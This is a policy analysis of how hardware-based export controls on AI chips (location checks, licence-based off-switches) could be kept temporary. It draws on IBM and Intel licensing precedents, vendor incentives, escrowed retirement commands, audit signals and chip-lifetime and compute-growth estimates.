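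IBM's current mainframe, the z17, already does much of what a chip control would need. According to IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025), a licence record for pay-as-you-go capacity lasts up to 180 days, and the extra capacity switches off automatically when the record expires. The machine reports to IBM when the customer turns capacity on, so IBM can bill for it. Customers can choose automatic renewal, which keeps postponing the expiry date without a new decision. If a chip control's licences gained the same feature, their three-month expiry would do very little to keep the control temporary.

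Customers typically lose the right to pay-as-you-go capacity when IBM stops marketing their model. A customer can easily remove the feature by selecting "Prepare System for Discontinuance" on a console and confirming, but this removes the licence records and leaves the spare processors locked.

### Intel's two failures

Intel tried to sell locked features twice, and buyers rejected both attempts. Its Upgrade Service offered a code that unlocked extra cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets one processor core handle two tasks at once. According to TechRadar, the service covered only the Pentium G6950, the reaction was "swift and hostile," and Intel soon dropped the service.

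The later programme, Intel On Demand, kept accelerators in server processors switched off until the customer paid. Accelerators are circuits that speed up particular jobs. Customers could pay once to activate them or pay according to use. Intel archived the programme's public code in November 2025 and has removed most of the documents from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concludes that Intel has abandoned the idea. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that On Demand covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors but is absent from Xeon 6.

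None of these reports mentions Intel unlocking the accelerators in processors it had already sold. If it hasn't, the lock has outlasted the business that justified it. Nvidia, by contrast, removed its mining limiter once the limiter had no purpose. Owners can't know in advance whether a vendor that loses interest in a control will remove it or leave it in place, so they need to have the means to retire it before then.

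Buyers' bargaining power probably explains much of the difference between IBM and Intel. The largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for silicon they had already bought, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative*. IBM's mainframe customers had few other suppliers, and many occasionally needed extra capacity. Nvidia sells to the same cloud companies as Intel, but they would find Nvidia's chips harder to replace, so they might accept a lock from Nvidia that they wouldn't accept from Intel.

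### Nvidia's interest in fleet data

Nvidia has some experience with paid locks: according to a reader's comment on the Tom's Hardware report, it uses licence servers for virtualisation on workstation GPUs. But it charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence, so its reason to keep that service is more likely to be the data.

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The company said the software could read a chip's condition but not change it, and that Nvidia's GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Less than a year later, Nvidia made the service compulsory for some overseas customers.

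Nvidia publishes the source code for the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on owners' machines, so they can inspect it. The service also checks daily for firmware tampering on the two newest chip generations. When the service became generally available, Nvidia said it would "continuously gather anonymous signals" about faults from chips across its customers' sites. It plans to use these signals to predict failures, which would help owners too, since a failing chip can ruin a long training run. But the predictions depend on a steady supply of data, so Nvidia would want to keep the connection open even if no government still cared where the chips were.

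Supporters of the Chip Security Act see such connections as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips already send data on temperature and power use, so adding a location check "requires minimal technical change". If so, restoring the check after it officially ended would be just as easy, as long as chips kept sending the other data.

### Companies that sell location checks

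A legal duty to verify locations also creates business for companies that do the verifying. In February 2026 GeoComply, a location-technology company, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published a paper urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. The paper predicts that location verification would probably be the main way to comply with the Act. GeoComply's software is on more than 200 million devices.

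The paper shows how a supplier can argue for keeping a control when the policy behind it loosens. The US government had just allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese buyers. The paper acknowledges that this "disrupts the status quo" but says location checks are still necessary because more advanced chips remain under embargo and Congress might tighten the rules again. Both points were reasonable at the time, but the second would justify keeping the checks after almost any relaxation, and the paper doesn't discuss when they might end.

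GeoComply's financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. The paper cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that smuggled chips may provide up to 40 per cent of China's capacity for training AI. But when a temporary control reaches its end date, its suppliers will still have contracts to protect, and they will know more about how it works than most of the legislators deciding whether to renew it.

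### Vendors' reasons to want the control gone

Chip vendors also stand to lose from remote control, because customers distrust it. Nvidia has campaigned publicly against built-in switches, and the trade group ITI (2025) warned Congress that American allies might prefer a "tracking-free" Chinese chip, even a slower one. ITI asked for a study of location verification instead of the bill as it then stood. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the bill 42 to 0, according to American Compass.

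In a March letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), the Act's lead sponsors argued that verification would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets". If they are right, a vendor that opposed the checks in 2026 could be defending them in 2032, because by then its access to some countries would depend on the checks. A vendor's opposition now is therefore weak evidence that it will help end the control later.

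### Keys and contracts

The obvious technical safeguard is to use separate keys for government controls and commercial licences. The approvers would hold the government key and the vendor the commercial one, so the vendor couldn't issue or withhold the government's licences. This fails if both kinds of licence act on the same circuit, because the vendor could still slow the chip with its own key. After the control had officially ended, a government could also ask the vendor to refuse a commercial licence to a company the government disliked.

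Each kind of licence therefore needs its own circuit, and the retirement fuse has to disable every circuit that can restrict the chip, no matter whose key operates it. It would be simpler to have no commercial locks on chips that carry a government control. Vendors would lose some income, though Intel's experience suggests that many buyers wouldn't have paid anyway.

A sales contract that bans reuse would cover what the keys can't, such as the vendor's use of location data. It should prohibit the vendor from using the control to sell features, collect debts, set prices or restrict resale. It also has to bind any company that later buys the vendor. An optional service would be acceptable only if customers could leave it without losing updates, repairs or future supplies. Nvidia's requirement for overseas neoclouds would not meet that condition.

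The main weakness of a contract is that the parties can change it. A vendor could offer a discount to customers who waive the ban, and most would probably accept. Someone who buys a chip second-hand may have no contract with the vendor. The ban would be stronger if it were a condition of the vendor's agreement with the approvers and every later owner could enforce it. Even then, it wouldn't protect owners from a government that ordered the vendor to resume the control.

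### A buyer's right to retire the control

Buyers could also have the right to trigger retirement themselves from the final date, in case any chips fail to retire automatically. The z17's Dual Control feature requires one employee to request a change and another to approve it. A similar rule would stop a single careless or dishonest employee from retiring a whole data centre's chips before the company had moved its customers' encrypted models elsewhere.

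If the vendor misuses the control, compensating buyers and taking away the vendor's commercial key would be better remedies than letting buyers retire the control early. Early retirement would harm the government that relies on the control, even though the vendor was at fault, and a vendor that wanted to escape the control could break the rules on purpose.

Retiring a control in firmware, such as a location check, requires a signed command, and the vendor might refuse to sign it or go bankrupt first. The vendor could reduce that risk by signing the command before the first sale and placing it in escrow with a neutral institution, which would release it on the agreed date. A court or government could still order the institution to withhold the command, so copies should be kept in several countries.

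A better version needs no institution to hold the command. If chips reject the command until rival time servers confirm that the final date has passed, nobody can misuse it early, and the vendor can give every buyer a copy with the chip. Escrow is then needed only for a second command that works before the final date, in case the approvers decide to end the control early when the vendor no longer exists.

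Either command is useless if a later update makes the chip ignore it. Buyers should therefore test the vendor's new firmware on a few chips whose final date has already passed. If the command stops working on those chips, buyers should refuse the update for the rest.

### Making it expensive to keep the channel

A fine deters a vendor only if the expected penalty exceeds what the vendor gains. If keeping the channel is worth V a year, and an auditor has a probability q of catching the vendor that year, the fine F has to satisfy:

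q × F > V

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the channel earns $200 million a year and the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it. The fine would then have to exceed $1 billion a year to deter the vendor. A modest fixed penalty could therefore become a routine business cost.

A deposit works better because the vendor has to prove that the control is gone. Buyers could hold back $500 of each chip's price, or $500 million for a million chips, and pay it only when inspectors confirm that the control has been retired. A vendor that doesn't cooperate loses the money even if no auditor catches it doing anything wrong. The right amount depends on how much the vendor could earn from the channel. IBM once charged at least $20,000 to unlock a single processor, so $500 might be far too little.

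Negotiators would also have to decide who gets the deposit if the government lawfully extends the control. Returning it to the vendor seems fair, since the vendor did nothing wrong. But losing it would give the vendor, a company with many lobbyists, a reason to oppose the extension. Vendors would raise their prices to cover that risk, and a buyer who badly wants the control to end might think the higher price worth paying.

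### How an auditor would notice commercial use

A vendor that reuses a control for business will leave traces in its records, but most of the signs also have innocent explanations.

| What the auditor finds | Commercial motive | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The retirement date moves when a new chip goes on sale | Fully released older chips would compete with the new one | The government revised its rules for the new generation |
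| Licences arrive late for customers with unpaid bills | Collecting debts | The same customers failed location checks |
| Identical chips run at different speeds in different countries | Charging more for full speed in some markets | The law sets different limits |
| Licences contain a price tier or product code | Selling features | The vendor reused an old file format |
| Retired chips still send usage data | Improving the vendor's products | The owner chose a monitoring service |

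The motive in the first row is old. IT Jungle (2008) described how locked capacity could hurt IBM's sales, because a customer with several years of spare power inside an existing server had little reason to buy the next one. A vendor whose older AI chips were about to regain full speed would have a similar problem, and keeping the controls in place until the new model had sold well would solve it.

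Suppose a vendor launches a new chip every two years, and the retirement date has changed three times, each time within a month before or after a launch. If the changes were unrelated to the launches, each would have a 1 in 12 chance of falling that close, and the chance that all three would is about 1 in 1,700. This pattern wouldn't prove a commercial motive, since governments also revise export rules when faster chips appear. The auditor should ask who first proposed each change and whether that person had seen the launch schedule.

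To run such checks, the auditor needs a record of every licence and every change of date, with the reason for each and the name of whoever requested it. The z17 lets customers see who acted on a licence record, but only for the previous 90 days, too short a period to reveal a pattern across product launches. The log for a chip control should cover the control's whole life, and owners should be able to read the entries about their own chips.

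The auditor could also buy the same chip through several dealers in different countries and compare how the vendor treats each one. Companies that sell location checks have the technical skills for this, but they shouldn't get the job because they would lose business if they found the control was no longer needed.

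## Relying on hardware replacement to end the control

Replacing hardware may not end the control, because a chip can lose most of its value and still work, and the control can last as long as the chip does. Owners might skip fuses, witnesses and auditors if every governed chip (one that carries the control) will be scrap in a few years, but estimates of chip life vary. The investor Michael Burry thinks companies really replace AI hardware every two to three years, according to the National Law Review. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, puts the useful life of his company's chips and servers at five to six years, according to Fortune (2026).

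### How long AI chips stay in use

Cloud companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives these periods from the companies' latest annual reports. The reports don't list GPUs separately, so the figures cover servers in general.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Some equipment cut from six to five in January 2025 |
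| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment raised to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

Amazon gave the pace of AI development as its reason for the cut. It also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper argues that Amazon and Meta could both be right, because an accounting life is how long one company expects to use a machine, not a physical property of the hardware. It therefore indicates when the first owner will give up a chip, which may be years before the chip fails. Companies also have a reason to choose long lives, because they raise reported profits. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its net income in 2025.

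Failure rates are better evidence of how long a chip could work. The most quoted figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Faults in the GPUs or their memory stopped training 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred chips. But as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, these were interruptions, and most memory errors need only a restart. The operators of Delta, a research cluster, replaced only four of 448 A100s in 895 days (0.36 per cent a year) and two of 608 H100s in 146 days (0.82 per cent a year).

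At the H100 rate, about 95 per cent of chips would survive six years. Two failures in five months are too few to establish the rate, and they provide no evidence about wear in older chips. But even if 9 per cent of working chips failed each year, more than half would still work after six years.

Cloud companies have also rented out chips for longer than their accounting lives. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud in 2025, eight years after launch. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason in either case. CoreWeave has contracts running into 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

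An A100 now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 in 2020, but by Zeoli's figures it costs about $0.40 an hour to run. If the rent keeps falling by 18 per cent a year, as it has so far, it will reach that cost in roughly five to seven years. Owners who are short of electricity might replace their A100s sooner, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

This year's shortages have probably lengthened chips' service lives further. The rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent in the five months to March 2026, according to Zeoli, which gave owners more reason to keep old chips running. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg blamed most of a rise in planned spending on component costs, particularly memory. TechSpot (2026) reports that Meta now puts memory from retired servers into new machines, and The Wall Street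 Journal found internal memos about running some non-AI servers for seven years instead of six. Neither measure applies to AI chips, so the higher rents are more direct evidence of how long those chips will stay in use.

### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

A control can fade even while every chip it covers is still in service, because new chips soon outnumber the old ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total computing power in use would eventually grow at about the same rate, since most of it would always be recent. The total has lately grown a little faster. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI chips* gives a newer figure, from November 2026, of 2.6 times in a year.

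Suppose that every AI chip in use carries a control and vendors then stop shipping it. If installed computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody scraps anything, the governed share after t years is:

1 ÷ gᵗ

The share falls to about 8 per cent in three years with 2.3-fold annual growth, which is slightly below the recent rate, but only to about 58 per cent with 1.2-fold annual growth.

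| Yearly growth in installed computing power | Governed share after three years, none scrapped | After three years, if owners scrap every chip at age six | After six years, none scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.2 times | 58% | 37% | 33% |
| 2.3 times | 8% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 2.6 times | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |

The third column assumes that growth was already steady before vendors dropped the control. Scrapping makes little difference when growth is fast, because few of the chips in use are old, but it matters much more when growth is slow.

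A fall in governed chips' share of all chips may satisfy someone who cares about the world total, but owners of governed chips still face the same restrictions. If a million governed chips are in use when vendors stop putting the control in new chips, nearly a million will still be in use three years later.

Dilution is also slowest for owners who can't buy new chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so the global growth rate mostly reflects American purchases. If the United States banned sales to a country, the governed chips already there could remain a large part of that country's stock for years.

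### When someone has to leave the control out

All these figures assume that new chips ship without the control. If every new generation includes it, the share of computing power under the control stays at 100 per cent however fast the total grows. Even if vendors left it out of half of their new computing power, the share after three years of 2.3-fold annual growth would be 54 per cent.

Fast growth in computing power can also establish a control quickly. If vendors put a new mechanism in every chip they sold, it would cover about 92 per cent of installed computing power within three years at the same growth rate. Aarne and Petrie expect governments would still have to deal with the older chips, first by taking a census and then by recalling some to add the mechanism.

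The next generation of chips will probably include the control by default, because engineers reuse circuits that already work. Someone has to argue for leaving it out, as with Selective Availability on GPS satellites.

The deadline for deciding to drop a control depends on where the control is. A vendor can remove a location check from the firmware just before the chips ship, or even afterwards. Engineers have to remove a control in the circuits before they finish the chip's layout. To remove Petrie's embedded off-switch, they would have to redesign much of the chip. CSIS estimates that major changes take two to three years, so the decision would have to come at least that long before the first sale.

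If a sponsor wants the chips that go on sale in January 2032 to be free of such a control, the vendor has to know by about the start of 2029. The older, governed model will probably stay on sale for a while after its successor appears. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was still selling A100s in the last quarter of 2023, more than a year after the first H100s. If the last governed chips were sold in early 2033 and worked for seven to nine years, some would still be under the control in 2040 or later, more than a decade after the decision to end it.

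A statute's expiry date can come too late to affect whether new chips include the mechanism. If a law required the mechanism until the end of 2031, engineers would have to include it in any chip due for sale before then. The vendor would probably keep selling that chip in 2032 instead of paying for a redesign. A sponsor who expects hardware replacement to end the control should therefore publish two dates, one for the law's expiry and an earlier one for the design decision.

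### Second-hand chips and their licence servers

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) describes the market for used AI chips as thin. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this is partly because owners rarely dismantle or move an installed rack, and because loan agreements at three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid the sale of GPU servers. But Zeoli says loans of this kind last three to five years, so more chips could come up for sale as borrowers repay. Resource Recycling estimates that Meta's sites alone hold millions of pieces of equipment that will eventually need to be retired, resold or recycled.

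Someone who buys a seven-year-old governed chip also depends on the vendor continuing to support it. In August 2025, eight years after the V100 launched, Nvidia released a version of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, that no longer supported the V100's generation. Owners could keep using an older version. They would not have that choice if the chip needed licences and the licensing authority kept raising the minimum firmware version, because the chip could no longer get a licence once the vendor stopped writing firmware for it.

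Some versions of the embedded off-switch might not work properly on chips that old. Petrie's calculations for these versions assume five years of licences. One type of block writes an antifuse for every licence it uses, and Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuses are enough for five years of daily licences. At that rate, the antifuses would run out after about five and a half years, and the block presumably couldn't accept another licence.

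Another type holds a 10,000-bit secret and needs about 20 licences a year, each revealing 50 bits. The licences could reveal up to half of the secret in five years and all of it in ten, which would let the owner forge new ones. An old chip might therefore lock permanently, or its control might stop working, depending on which blocks its designers chose. Designers should plan for chips to stay in use for at least nine years, as long as Google kept renting out the P100, and preferably longer.

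Resale can also look like smuggling. Aarne and Petrie suggest random inspections to check that the registered owner still has each device. They also suggest that devices log when they are off, so that inspectors can ask owners to explain the gaps. Under a third proposal, an authority could disable chips that aren't where the registry lists them. A chip that spent six months in a dealer's warehouse might raise suspicion under all three measures. A used chip would need a registry entry that the seller can transfer, like a car's registration. Scrapping needs a record too. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and without such a rule inspectors couldn't easily tell a discarded chip from a stolen one.

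The last owners of governed chips face the greatest risk. After six years of 2.3-fold annual growth, governed chips would make up only 0.7 per cent of the world's computing power, and an agency would have little reason to keep paying for licence servers. But closing the servers would stop every remaining chip that locks down when its licence expires, so the authority's duty to release chips before closing the servers should last as long as any registered chip still works.

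### When turnover ends a control too early

Turnover can also end a control that people still need. If new chips shipped without the mechanism and total installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.3 each year, more than half of it would be outside the control within a year. This might be acceptable for a location check that only has to find older chips, but it would ruin an agreement to limit AI training, because developers could train on the new chips.

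Changing a flexHEG's ruleset requires the approvers' signatures, but a country with its own chip factories can leave the device out of its chips without anyone's approval. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that states keep renegotiating which chips need the device and that inspectors visit factories to look for unregistered production.

Long design cycles make this harder, because a vendor has to decide in 2029 whether anyone will need the control in 2032. A vendor could postpone the choice by building the mechanism into every chip and writing the retirement fuse at the factory if the control has ended by then. The unused circuits would take up little space. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5 per cent to a chip's area. But buyers would have to trust the fuse, and a government that suspects backdoors would much prefer a chip that never contained the mechanism.

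An agreement between rivals probably needs to rely on hardware replacement to end the control, but a location check on exported chips doesn't, because the vendor can leave the code out of the firmware at any time. Negotiators of such an agreement should require the same signatures to leave the mechanism out of a new chip generation as to end the control, because at current growth rates the two decisions have nearly the same effect on total computing power within three years.
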